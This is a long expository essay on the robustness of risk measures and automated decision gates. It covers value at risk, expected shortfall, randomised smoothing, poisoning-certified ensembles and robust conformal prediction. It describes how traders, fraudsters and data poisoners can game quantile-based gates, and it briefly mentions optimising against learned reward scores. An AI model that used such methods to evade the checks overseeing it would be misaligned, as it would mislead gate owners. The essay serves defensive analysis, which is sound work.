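$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(Y) = \inf\{x : P(Y \le x) \ge p\}, \qquad \mathrm{ES}_p(Y) = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(Y)\,du.$$

Suppose a trader can choose between two plans. Plan A loses $1,000 with probability 0.9% and otherwise loses nothing. Plan B always loses $10. Plan A's 99% value at risk is $0, because it loses nothing in more than 99% of cases. Its expected shortfall is $900, because the worst 1% of cases consists of the 0.9% chance of losing $1,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing nothing. Plan B's value at risk and expected shortfall are both $10. A gate that minimises value at risk therefore selects plan A, and one that minimises expected shortfall selects plan B.

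If plan A's loss were $1 million instead of $1,000, its value at risk would still be $0. *Expected Shortfall*, a paper that argues for replacing value at risk, notes that it is easy to construct portfolios with the same value at risk but very different losses in the worst cases.

### The case for the quantile

The main argument for value at risk is that a few bad records have little effect on a quantile. In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) used 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio from Société Générale. The 99% value at risk was $8.887 million and the expected shortfall was $9.291 million, less than 5% higher. When they added one scenario and varied the size of its loss, the effect on value at risk was bounded, but the effect on expected shortfall grew in proportion to the added loss. By their formula, one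 extra loss of $20 million raises expected shortfall by about $1.1 million, or 12%.

An attacker who can only add records can lower expected shortfall much less than they can raise it. By the same formula, adding one harmless scenario lowers it by about $400.

Cont and colleagues also prove a general result using Hampel's definition of robustness. An estimate is robust in this sense if a small change in the distribution that generates the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate, for all sufficiently large samples. Value at risk meets this definition wherever the *p*-quantile is unique, but expected shortfall and the ordinary mean never do.

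The problem extends to *coherent* risk measures, which satisfy four axioms. A larger loss must never have a lower risk, adding a fixed loss must raise the risk by that amount, doubling a position must double its risk, and the risk of two positions together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Cont and colleagues study measures that are weighted averages of quantiles. For these measures, the last axiom, subadditivity, requires that the weights never fall as the losses get worse, so the most extreme quantiles always have some weight. An adversary who contaminates a tiny share of the data can move those quantiles by any amount.

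Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, give a shorter argument. Expected shortfall can also be written as a minimum:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p(Y) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(Y-t,\,0)]}{1-p} \right\}.$$

For any fixed *t*, the expression in braces is an average over the loss distribution, so its value for a mixture of two distributions is the mixture of its two values. The minimum for the mixture has to use the same *t* for both parts, so it can't be lower than the mixture of the two separate minimums. If an adversary replaces a share ε of the distribution *P* with a loss of size κ, this gives

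$$\mathrm{ES}_p\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\delta_\kappa\big) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{ES}_p(P) + \varepsilon\kappa.$$

The right-hand side grows without limit as κ increases, however small ε is. The 99% value at risk, by contrast, stays bounded under any contamination below its breakdown point of 1%.

Cont and colleagues suggest fixing this by leaving out the most extreme quantiles, for example by averaging only those between 99% and 99.99%. The result is robust in Hampel's sense but no longer coherent. With 1,000 scenarios, however, the largest loss still has a weight of about 9% in the new average, compared with 10% in expected shortfall, so one false record does nearly as much damage as before. Hampel's definition applies to very large samples, so a gate owner with 1,000 records gets little protection from meeting it.

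### Robustness as blindness to the tail

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to Hampel's definition because it treats two distributions as close if they differ only in a small share of cases, however large the difference in those cases is. By this measure, plan A and a version that loses $1 billion are at most 0.009 apart. To meet the definition, a summary must barely change whenever this distance is small, so it has to ignore the size of very rare losses. They point out that misjudging these losses led to dramatic underestimates of risk in the financial crisis.

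They also object to dividing summaries into robust and non-robust ones, and propose a graded scale. To the usual distance between two distributions μ and ν they add the difference between their averages of some function ψ:

$$d_\psi(\mu,\nu) = d_{\mathrm{Proh}}(\mu,\nu) + \left|\int \psi\,d\mu - \int \psi\,d\nu\right|.$$

Here *d*<sub>Proh</sub> is the Prohorov distance, which ignores the size of rare losses. With ψ(*x*) = |*x*|<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*, moving a share ε of the probability out to κ counts as a small change only if εκ<sup>*k*</sup> is also small. A higher *k* therefore rules out more of the adversary's options. The *index of qualitative robustness* is 1/*k* for the lowest *k* at which the summary becomes robust (strictly, the limit of such values).

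| Summary | Index |
|---|---|
| Value at risk (where the quantile is unique) | ∞ |
| Mean | 1 |
| Expected shortfall | 1 |
| Mean loss plus a multiple of the root-mean-square excess above it | 1/2 |
| Logarithm of the average of *e*<sup>loss</sup> | 0 |

Convex risk measures never penalise diversification. If they depend only on the loss distribution, their highest possible index is 1. *Law-invariant risk measures* (Koch-Medina and Munari, 2014) connects the index to the heaviest tails for which a measure remains finite and continuous.

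The index is useful for comparing types of measure, but it doesn't show how much more sensitive expected shortfall is than the mean. The 99% expected shortfall averages over only 1% of the cases, so a false record beyond the quantile moves it about 100 times as far as it moves the mean. Explicit error bounds are more useful to the owner of a gate. *Quantitative Statistical Robustness for Tail-Dependent Law Invariant Risk Measures* (Wang, Xu and Ma, 2020) derives such bounds for a range of measures when the contamination is restricted. For expected shortfall, the formula with the minimum implies that if an adversary changes a share ε of the losses by at most *D* each, the measure moves by at most ε*D*/(1 − *p*). Changing 0.1% of the records by up to $10,000 each can move the 99% expected shortfall by at most $1,000. A gate that caps every recorded loss limits *D*, which makes expected shortfall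 much less fragile.

The verdict also depends on how we measure the distance between distributions. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) reports that the mean, value at risk and expected shortfall are all continuous under the Wasserstein distance, which depends on both how much probability moves and how far. For value at risk, this requires that the distribution have no gap at the quantile. Plan A comes close to having such a gap, because the quantile would jump from $0 to $1,000 if the probability of the loss rose above 1%. Distributions with such gaps may be rare in data that nobody has manipulated, but a trader who optimises against value at risk has a reason to create them.

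### Optimising under a slightly wrong model

Both sides of this debate compare value at risk and expected shortfall on the same portfolio. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019) argue in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* that this is unrealistic, because a bank with a limit on one measure will choose a different portfolio from a bank with a limit on the other.

1. The bank has a model of the world, represented by a random loss *X*. The model is the best available but not exactly right.
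2. It chooses a position *g*, which loses *g*(*X*), to make the risk measure ρ(*g*(*X*)) as small as possible. The best choice is *g*<sub>*X*</sub>.
3. The true loss is *Z*, which is close to *X*. The bank's real risk is therefore ρ(*g*<sub>*X*</sub>(*Z*)), although it believes the risk is ρ(*g*<sub>*X*</sub>(*X*)).
4. The measure is robust if, for at least one best position, the difference between the real and the believed risk shrinks to zero as *Z* approaches *X*.

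The bank in this account does not exploit errors in the model, and the difference between *X* and *Z* is unintentional. The fourth step is also lenient, because it requires only one well-behaved best position.

In all three optimisation problems, the bank must raise at least *x*₀ by taking on losses. A *pricing density* γ gives the market price of cover in each state of the world. If γ is 5 in some state, a buyer pays five times the expected loss for cover in that state. A position with losses *g*(*X*) raises E[γ*g*(*X*)], and the problems differ in which positions the bank may choose.

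| Positions allowed | Best position under value at risk | Is value at risk robust? | When expected shortfall is robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain or loss | None exists, because value at risk has no lower limit | No | If γ never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*) |
| Between 0 and the original loss *X* | Keep the whole loss in states with total probability 1 − *p*, and cap it at *q* in all others | No | If γ is constant, or is continuous and has a continuous distribution |
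| Between 0 and a maximum loss *m* | Lose *m* in states with total probability 1 − *p*, and *q* in all others | No | Same condition as in the row above |

In the first problem, the bank sells cover for an enormous loss in the worst 1 − *p* of cases and keeps the proceeds as a gain in all the others. A larger hidden loss gives a lower value at risk. In the third problem, the bank takes the maximum loss *m* in the states where γ is highest, since the market pays most for cover there. It adds states until their total probability is 1 − *p*, the most that value at risk leaves out. The second problem is similar, but the bank ranks the states by (*X* − *q*)γ.

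The best position in the second and third problems thus has a jump exactly at the *p*-quantile. If the true probability of the large-loss states is even slightly above 1 − *p*, value at risk jumps from *q* to a much higher number. Embrechts and colleagues prove that value at risk is not robust in any of the three problems, under any of the distances they consider. For the second and third problems, they assume that optimisation cannot reduce value at risk to zero and that the cut-off between the two groups of states has probability zero.

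The best position under expected shortfall has almost the same form in these two problems, often including the jump, but expected shortfall is still robust. It already includes the losses beyond the quantile, so a small increase in their probability changes it only a little. In the first problem, if γ stays below the limit, the best position is a constant loss of *x*₀, which has no model error. If γ exceeds the limit, there is no best position and expected shortfall fails too. Krätschmer and colleagues' point about distances also applies to the second problem, where expected shortfall is generally not robust if the distance ignores the size of rare losses, unless a further condition restricts the tails.

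*Insurance valuation* (2020) gives a worked example of optimising against a risk score. An insurer has liabilities with a 90% value at risk of about 1.62. It can buy an asset that pays 1.5 per unit if the liabilities stay at or below that level and costs 3 per unit otherwise. Buying 1.082 units reduces the 90% value at risk to zero but adds about 3.25 to every loss in the worst tenth of cases. Prudent management would require the insurer to bet against this asset.

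### The example with a small error

If the true probability of plan A's $1,000 loss is 1.1% instead of 0.9%, the plan's value at risk rises from $0 to $1,000, while its expected shortfall rises only from $900 to $1,000.

| Probability that plan A loses $1,000 | Mean loss | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 | $0 | $500 |
| 0.9% | $9 | $0 | $900 |
| 1.1% | $11 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
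| 2% | $20 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Shapiro and Li derive the same pattern for any two-outcome loss. As the probability of the loss rises, value at risk jumps in a single step, while expected shortfall rises in a straight line until the probability reaches 1 − *p* and then stays flat. Beyond that point, expected shortfall is the same for a 1.1% risk as for a 2% risk, although the mean differs. A weakness of the mean is that it ranks plan A slightly ahead of plan B ($9 against $10) when the probability is 0.9%.

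The problem remains even with a perfectly correct model if the gate estimates value at risk from samples. If the true probability of a loss is 0.9% and each sample has 1,000 simulated outcomes, about 29% of samples contain more than ten losses and give a value at risk of $1,000. If the true probability is 1.1%, about 46% contain ten or fewer and give $0. The estimated expected shortfall is also noisy, but it is almost never $0, because each loss in the sample adds $100, up to a maximum of $1,000.

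Adding a safety margin moves the jump without removing it. Embrechts and colleagues study a bank that minimises the worst value at risk over all models within a distance ε of its own. In a simple version of the third problem, this makes value at risk robust, but the best position still has a large loss with small probability, now with a margin of ε before the jump. Similarly, a gate that adds 0.2 percentage points to every estimated probability would reject plan A but approve a plan that loses $1,000 with probability 0.7%.

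*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) recommends median shortfall, the median of the losses beyond value at risk. Median shortfall keeps much of the quantile's resistance to false records. But the median of the worst 1% of losses is the 99.5% quantile, so a plan that loses $1,000 with probability 0.4% and nothing otherwise would score $0 and pass.

### How a trader can defeat expected shortfall

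A limit on expected shortfall does constrain plans that can only lose money. Suppose a plan loses *L* with a probability π below 1 − *p*, and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected shortfall is π*L*/(1 − *p*). A limit of $50 at the 99% level therefore caps the plan's expected loss, π*L*, at $0.50. The trader can still risk a huge loss, but the maximum allowed probability falls in proportion to the loss's size.

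This protection disappears if gains can offset losses within the worst 1% of cases. Consider a position that gains $100 with probability 99.99% and loses $9,900 with probability 0.01%. The worst 1% of cases includes the entire loss, but also a 0.99% chance of gaining $100. The two cancel exactly, so the expected shortfall is zero. It is also zero for a position 1,000 times as large, which can lose $9.9 million.

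Traders with limited liability like such positions because they share in the gains and can lose no more than their jobs and reputations. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove that in many standard market models a limit on expected shortfall does not reduce the utility such a trader can achieve. A limit on value at risk is a weaker constraint and also fails. They also describe earlier work in which a limit on value at risk led conventionally risk-averse traders to reduce their losses in some bad states by accepting larger losses in the worst ones.

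Whether the trader can buy the position depends on prices. With no interest, a guaranteed $100 costs $100. To pay for it, the trader has to sell cover for a $10,000 loss at a price of $100, which is 100 times the expected loss of $1. In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, Armstrong and Brigo (2019) show that in a complete market, where traders can buy or sell any pattern of payoffs, a 99% expected-shortfall limit fails if and only if this ratio, called the pricing density, reaches 100 in some states. Embrechts and colleagues need a corresponding condition for their first problem.

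In the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option prices, the density normally has no upper limit, so the constraint fails at every level. If all assets have normally distributed returns and there are no options, the constraint fails only when traders can earn an extra return of more than about 2.7 standard deviations, which is unrealistic over a year or less. Armstrong and Brigo also tested options on the S&P 500 share index. Whether the constraint failed depended heavily on the probability model, but with some reasonable models it failed even when it averaged over a very small share of the worst cases.

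Expected shortfall grows only in proportion to the position, so a position with zero expected shortfall still has zero at any size. Armstrong and Brigo recommend a penalty that grows faster than the loss, such as the average squared loss with gains counted as zero. In the example, multiplying the position by 1,000 multiplies this penalty by a million. They prove that limits of this kind restrain traders in markets with a finite number of assets and no riskless profits. Like the variance, however, the penalty is sensitive to a single false record. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) proposes keeping value at risk or expected shortfall and applying the limit continuously during the trading period, which also restores the limit's effect.

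### Gates outside finance

Embrechts and colleagues describe their framework as general, and its definition of robustness needs only a choice, a model and a small error in the model. But their proofs also assume a market that prices losses in each state, a bank that knows these prices and can fit its position to them precisely, and a loss with a continuous distribution. The first problem and Armstrong and Brigo's results also require that positions can be unlimited in size. Few parties scored by automated gates have all this freedom.

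The third problem carries over best to settings without a market, because it needs only a bounded loss and some benefit from accepting it. Suppose a courier must deliver 95% of parcels within two days. It can leave the most expensive 5% in a warehouse for a month and still meet the target. The average delay of the slowest 5% is then 30 days. If the courier miscalculates and leaves 5.1%, the 95% quantile jumps from two days to 30. The saving on each expensive parcel takes the place of a market price.

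A payment gate can have the same weakness. Suppose it blocks an order if the 95% quantile of the loss is above zero. A thief who keeps the estimated probability of fraud at 4% passes whether the order is for $500 or $5,000. With the larger order, the mean loss would rise from $20 to $200, and the 95% expected shortfall from $400 to $4,000. A good fraud model would probably raise its estimate for the larger order, which limits the attack, but under the quantile rule alone the thief has no reason to choose the smaller one.

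The argument is weaker if the subject bears the extreme losses personally or cannot control how likely they are. It also doesn't apply directly to a gate that uses only the probability of an event, because such a gate doesn't measure severity. All these theorems assume that the model is nearly right, so subjects that search for its mistakes, as happens when optimising against learned reward scores, pose a different problem.

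Expected shortfall doesn't help if the extreme loss is missing from the sample. An event with probability 0.01% is absent from about 90% of samples of 1,000 outcomes. In those samples, if all other outcomes are zero, the sample mean, value at risk and expected shortfall are also zero. A hard cap on what the subject can lose, like the maximum *m* in the third problem, works without an estimate of the probability, as long as the gate's owner can enforce it.

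## Proved bounds: smoothed means and medians, voting models and conformal sets

When an adversary alters an input, the theory of contamination doesn't guarantee that the model's new prediction will resemble the old one. *Randomised smoothing* provides such a guarantee. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and summarises the outputs. If the adversary's change is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the altered input are hard to tell apart from those of the original, so the summary can't change much, however erratic the model is.

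A *certificate* is a proved limit on what an adversary with a stated budget can do to an output. Smoothing adds normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to each number in the input. The size of the adversary's change, *r*, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those numbers. When *r* = σ/2, the distributions of noisy copies of the original and changed inputs share about 80% of their probability.

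*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applied the idea to class labels. The model classifies each noisy copy, and the most common class becomes the output. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most *z*, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(95%) is 1.645. If a share *p* of the noisy copies gets the same class, and *p* is more than half, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the output. When *p* is 99%, this limit is 2.33σ. Most gates use a number rather than a label, however, and what can be proved about a number depends on how the noisy outputs are summarized.

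### Smoothed means and percentiles

Object detectors draw boxes around the things in a picture, so their outputs are coordinates. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, compare two ways of smoothing such outputs. Suppose the model's output always lies between *l* and *u*, and the mean over the noisy copies is *g*. Let *m* = (*g* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*) be the position of the mean within that range. After any change of size at most *r*, the new mean *g*′ satisfies

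$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(m) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; g' \;\le\; l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(m) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the mean score is 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the change is half the noise scale, then *m* is 0.1 and Φ⁻¹(*m*) is −1.28. Subtracting and adding 0.5 gives −1.78 and −0.78, so the new mean lies between 3.7 and 21.7. The bound is loosest in the middle of the scale, where a mean of 50 could move anywhere from 30.9 to 69.1.

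The formula needs *l* and *u* because it has to hold for every model with the same mean. The worst such model outputs 100 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. A tenth of the noisy copies of the original input fall on the high side, and the adversary moves the input directly towards the boundary until 21.7% do. If the scale ran to 1,000, the worst model would output 1,000 for only 1% of the copies, and the same change could raise the mean from 10 to 33.9. On a scale up to a million, it could raise the mean to about 83, and on a scale with no upper limit, there is no bound on how far the mean could rise.

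The bound for a percentile has a different form. After the change, the *p*-percentile of the noisy outputs lies between two other percentiles of the *original* noisy outputs:

$$p_{\text{low}} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right), \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the input changes by half the noise scale, the new median lies between the old 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles, and the new 95th percentile lies between the old 87.4th and 98.4th percentiles. The formula doesn't include the model's output range because the proof uses the share of noisy outputs at or below a given value, which is between 0 and 1 for any model.

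This protects high quantiles better than the theory of contamination would suggest. Altering the input replaces about 20% of the probability in the noisy cloud, and an adversary who could freely choose 20% of the values could push a 95% quantile up without limit. Here the adversary can only shift the cloud slightly, which makes rare outputs only somewhat more common. The top 1.6% of the original outputs can grow to at most 5% of the new ones.

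A gate's owner usually cares about one side of the bound at a time. Suppose a gate blocks a payment when the summary of the noisy scores is above a threshold, and the adversary can make a change of half the noise scale. A gate on the median is certain to keep blocking a fraud if more than 69.1% of the noisy copies score above the threshold, and certain to keep passing an honest payment if fewer than 30.9% do. A gate on the 95% quantile is certain to keep blocking if more than 12.6% score above the threshold, and certain to keep passing if fewer than 1.6% do. The higher quantile therefore makes it harder for an adversary to hide fraud but easier to cause false alarms, as it does with contaminated votes.

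### A certified object detector

Chiang and colleagues tested median smoothing on YOLOv3, a widely used detector, with 5,000 photographs. They set the noise scale σ to 0.25 and allowed changes of up to 0.36, or 1.44σ. The certified limits for each coordinate's median are therefore the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. A box counted as certified if its label could not change and it still overlapped the true box by at least half when every coordinate took its worst permitted value.

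Average precision, the score used here, combines the share of reported boxes that are right with the share of real objects found. On untouched images, the original detector scored 48.7% and the smoothed one about 32%. The smoothed detector's certified score was about 4.2%. Most of the loss on untouched images came from adding noise to the input of a detector that had never trained on noisy images. Without a program that removed most of the noise before detection, the smoothed detector scored only 9.5%, and 0.4% certified. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN scored slightly higher than YOLOv3 before smoothing but had less than half its certified precision afterwards, so accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to certified precision.

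Chiang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed detector, and the attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%. They conclude that the certificate is probably quite loose. That is plausible, because the certificate allows for every coordinate taking its worst value at once, which a real attack may not achieve. But the attack took only 20 steps and estimated its direction from five noisy copies at a time, so a stronger one might have done more damage. A certificate gives an upper limit on how much an attacker can manipulate a gate, and a successful attack gives a lower limit. Here the two limits are far apart. The method ran the detector 2,000 times per picture.

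### Certified confidence

The bound for the mean looks weak next to the bound for the median partly because it ignores how the noisy scores are spread. It treats a model that gives every noisy copy a score of 10 the same as one that gives a tenth of the copies 100 and the rest 0. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, use the whole distribution of noisy scores instead. For each possible score *s*, they bound how far the share of copies scoring above *s* can fall or rise, then add up these bounds to get one for the mean.

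The table shows the results of both methods for two invented payments, again for a change of half the noise scale. Each payment has a mean score of 10. The first payment's noisy scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 2. For the second, 96% of the noisy copies score 6.25 and 4% score 100.

| Summary of the noisy scores | First payment: before | First payment: certified range | Second payment: before | Second payment: certified range |
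|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, from the mean and the 0–100 scale alone | 10 | 3.7 to 21.7 | 10 | 3.7 to 21.7 |
| Mean, from the whole distribution | 10 | 9 to 11 | 10 | 7.4 to 16.1 |
| Median | 10 | 9 to 11 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 95% quantile | 13.3 | 12.3 to 14.3 | 6.25 | 6.25 to 100 |

For the first payment, the mean's disadvantage disappears. For the second, the 95% quantile is fragile because it sits just below a large jump. It can rise from 6.25 to 100, while the mean can rise by only about six points. The median doesn't move, but it also doesn't reflect the 4% of copies with the highest possible score, which may be the only sign of fraud.

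These figures assume that the system knows the distribution exactly. In practice it estimates the distribution from samples, which can't rule out a few huge outputs, so bounding the mean again requires a known range. With the 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence level that Kumar and colleagues used, up to 0.6% of the probability could be at the top of the scale without appearing in the samples. This would raise the first payment's upper limit from 11 to about 13, or to about 33 on a scale up to 1,000.

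Kumar and colleagues mainly studied the confidence of image classifiers. In the voting method, a noisy copy that the model assigns to a class with 51% confidence counts as much as one it assigns with 99%. A label can therefore have a large certified radius even if the model's confidence in it was low on every copy. Their plots for two standard image collections showed almost no relation between the radius and the model's confidence. Some images had a small radius despite high confidence, and many others had a large radius despite low confidence. A gate that treated the certified radius as a measure of confidence would accept many low-confidence predictions.

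Their method can certify that the average confidence stays above a threshold, or that it stays below one. The experiments cover only the first kind of certificate, which protects against an adversary who wants sound predictions to look doubtful. A gate that approves confident predictions mainly needs the second kind, because its adversary wants to raise the confidence of a wrong prediction. Neither kind shows that the confidence was justified. Kumar and colleagues point out that they give no guarantee about the model's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is 99% confident in a wrong answer, the first kind of certificate proves only that an attacker can't easily lower that confidence.

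### The median of models trained on separate data

Smoothing protects against altered inputs but does nothing about a model that learned from poisoned records. The theory of contamination doesn't help there either if one bad record can change the whole model, since all the summaries of its prediction then move together. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, get around this by making sure that one record can reach only one model:

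1. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one of *T* blocks, where *T* is odd. The rule looks only at the record itself, so inserting a record doesn't move any of the others.
2. The system trains one model on each block. Training has no random element, so an unchanged block always produces the same model.
3. For a new case, the system outputs the median of the *T* predictions.

Each inserted or deleted record changes one block and so at most one prediction. Assume the worst, that a single change lets the adversary choose that model's prediction at will. If *h* of the models predict a value at or below a threshold, the median stays at or below it as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

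$$R = h - \frac{T+1}{2}.$$

Suppose 101 models estimate the price of a house, and 90 of them predict $400,000 or less. The median stays at or below $400,000 as long as at least 51 predictions do, so the adversary can insert or delete any 39 records without pushing it above that price. Overwriting a record counts as one deletion and one insertion. The same count gave the decision breakdown point for a gate on the median of 21 scores, but here it is a count of training records. The bound requires no assumption about how the data are distributed or what kind of model the owner uses.

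The mean of the models' outputs would have no such certificate for house prices, because one corrupted model could output any price. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean would have a certificate and could sometimes tolerate more changes than the median, as with contaminated votes.

The method leaves each model little data to learn from. With 2,600 house sales and 101 blocks, each model would have about 26 sales. In the tests, the largest certificates required splitting the data so finely that the best achievable accuracy fell by up to 28%. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore try two ways to make better use of fewer models. They let the blocks overlap, which gives each model more data but also lets one bad record reach several models. They also check how many changes each model can withstand. If each of the 90 models in the example could withstand any single change to its block, the adversary would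 need two changes per model, and the certificate would rise from 39 to 79.

The largest certified numbers come from these variants, which rely on different assumptions. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, and on national life expectancies, the overlapping version with the extra check certified about half of the test predictions against changes to 1% of the training data, or roughly 26 records. A prediction counted only if it was certain to stay within 15% of the true price or three years of the true life expectancy. The extra check retrains the model with each record left out in turn, so it covers deletions but not insertions. It can still help against an adversary who files false records but can't remove true ones. If the false records are already in the training data, deleting them would restore the clean data, so the certificate shows that a model trained on the clean data would also have made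 a prediction within these limits.

A simpler method, which also covers insertions, certified 30% of the Ames predictions against changes to 4% of the data. It predicts the median price of the *k* most similar houses in the training data. The same count applies because a false record can displace at most one of these neighbours. The method's weakness is its accuracy when there is no attack. On every dataset, the ensembles of models certified more predictions against small attacks, up to 3.5 times as many, while the nearest-neighbour method did better only against large attacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested fairly simple models on at most a few hundred thousand records. Training hundreds of copies of a large neural network on small fractions of its data would be much less attractive.

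### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a gate a set of possible answers in place of a single number. If the set contains one label, the gate can act on it, and if it contains several, the gate can pass the case to a human. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train a model, and keep *n* labelled cases out of the training data for calibration.
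2. Give each calibration case a score for how badly the model did on it, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
3. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores. The threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

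With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.8, the set contains every label whose predicted probability is at least 20%. For any model and any distribution of data, the set contains the true label with probability at least 90%, provided the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. The score of its true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

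The threshold is a quantile, so an adversary who corrupts enough scores can raise it to the maximum. If 10 of the 99 scores are overwritten with the highest possible value, only 89 original scores remain, so the 90th smallest, which sets the threshold, is a false one. Every set then contains every label. The coverage guarantee still holds trivially, but the gate sends everything to the reviewers. With nine false scores, the threshold could rise no further than the largest original score. An adversary who can only add scores needs 11 to make every set contain every label.

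Attacks in the other direction make the sets too small, so the gate acts on wrong answers. Overwriting the ten highest scores with zeros lowers the threshold to the old 80th smallest score. Coverage then falls from 90% to 80%, which doubles the error rate. If the adversary can only add ten zeros, the threshold drops by one place and coverage falls to 89%. An owner who mainly fears missed fraud should therefore worry much more about edits to the calibration records than about additions.

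Altered inputs do more damage than this. The proof holds only if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, and a case an adversary has tampered with does not. In tests on small photographs, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025, *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*) found that very small changes to the images brought the coverage of ordinary conformal sets close to zero.

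### Robust conformal sets

Most robust versions assume that the original input is within a distance *r* of the altered one. For each label, they compute the best score the label could have on any input within that distance of the altered input, and they include the label if this score passes the threshold. The new set therefore contains every label in the original input's set, so coverage under attack is at least as high as ordinary coverage. The sets also grow, because wrong labels are judged by their best score too.

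Randomised smoothing supplies the bounds on the scores. Earlier methods used the mean score over noisy copies, which required scores with a limited range and about 10,000 copies of each input. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski use a percentile instead. A label passes if at least a share *p* of the noisy copies, usually 60%, give it a score that meets a threshold set by calibration. To cover changes of up to half the noise scale, the system lowers the required share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5), or about 40%. The scores no longer need a limited range, and about 150 copies per image are enough, because a yes-or-no count takes fewer samples to estimate well. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best earlier method returned all 1,000 labels at 90% coverage with 2,000 copies per image, while the new one gave informative sets.

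*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduces the number of noisy copies to one. The method adds noise once to each calibration case and each new case, and calibrates to a higher coverage than the target. If an attack can change the input by up to half the noise scale and the target is 90%, the method calibrates to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5), or 96.3%, because the worst attack can then reduce coverage only to 90%. Processing 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a large model took less than three minutes, compared with almost six hours for the counting method with 128 copies.

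The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. All the sets guarantee at least 90% coverage against changes up to the stated size.

| Largest change covered | Average labels per set, σ = 0.25 | Average labels per set, σ = 0.5 | Coverage on untouched images, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 92.1% |
| 0.12 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 93.7% |
| 0.18 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 95.1% |
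| 0.25 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 96.6% |
| 0.37 | 10 | 4.5 | 98.0% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5.3 | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

More noise makes the sets larger for small changes, but they grow more slowly as the change to be covered increases. The sudden jumps to ten labels seem to come from having too few calibration cases. Covering a change of 0.75 with σ = 0.5 requires a target of 99.7% coverage on untouched images, and no threshold can guarantee that with fewer than about 370 calibration cases. The experiment used about 205, so the method had to return all ten labels. An owner who wants protection against larger changes may need more calibration data before a better model would help.

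Even with the smaller sets, a gate that acts only on single labels would rarely act. On ImageNet, with protection only against changes of 0.06, the average set had 14 labels and about 14% of the sets had at most one. The gate would pass the other 86% to its reviewers.

The one-copy method's guarantee holds only on average over the random noise, and Zargarbashi and colleagues note that an adversary can break it if the noise is fixed. The system therefore has to draw new noise for every case, so the same input can get a different set each time. This matters more for gates than for benchmarks, because a fraudster who can submit a payment repeatedly gets a new draw with every attempt. Methods that average over many noisy copies vary less between attempts.

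All these methods assume clean calibration data. The 2025 paper *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* describes work by Scholten and Günnemann that removes this assumption. They combine models trained on separate parts of the data, much as Hammoudeh and Lowd do, and prove coverage against poisoned training data and altered inputs at the same time.

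### Features the adversary can't reach

A limit on distance suits network traffic poorly, as it does payments, because the adversary can change some numbers freely and others not at all. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) starts from this difference. It studies language models that read a description of network traffic and decide whether it is an attack. An intruder controls features such as the number of packets sent and the duration of a connection, but not those that depend on the remote computer.

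Li's first defence is to calibrate on altered traffic. If the owner knows how intruders change their traffic and can imitate it, the calibration cases and the new cases again come from the same source, so the ordinary proof guarantees 90% coverage. If the imitation is imperfect, coverage can fall by as much as the *total variation distance* between the scores in calibration and in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. An attack prepared on a different model left coverage close to its target. An attacker who could query the real model's scores and adjust the traffic after each answer reduced coverage by up to 19 percentage points.

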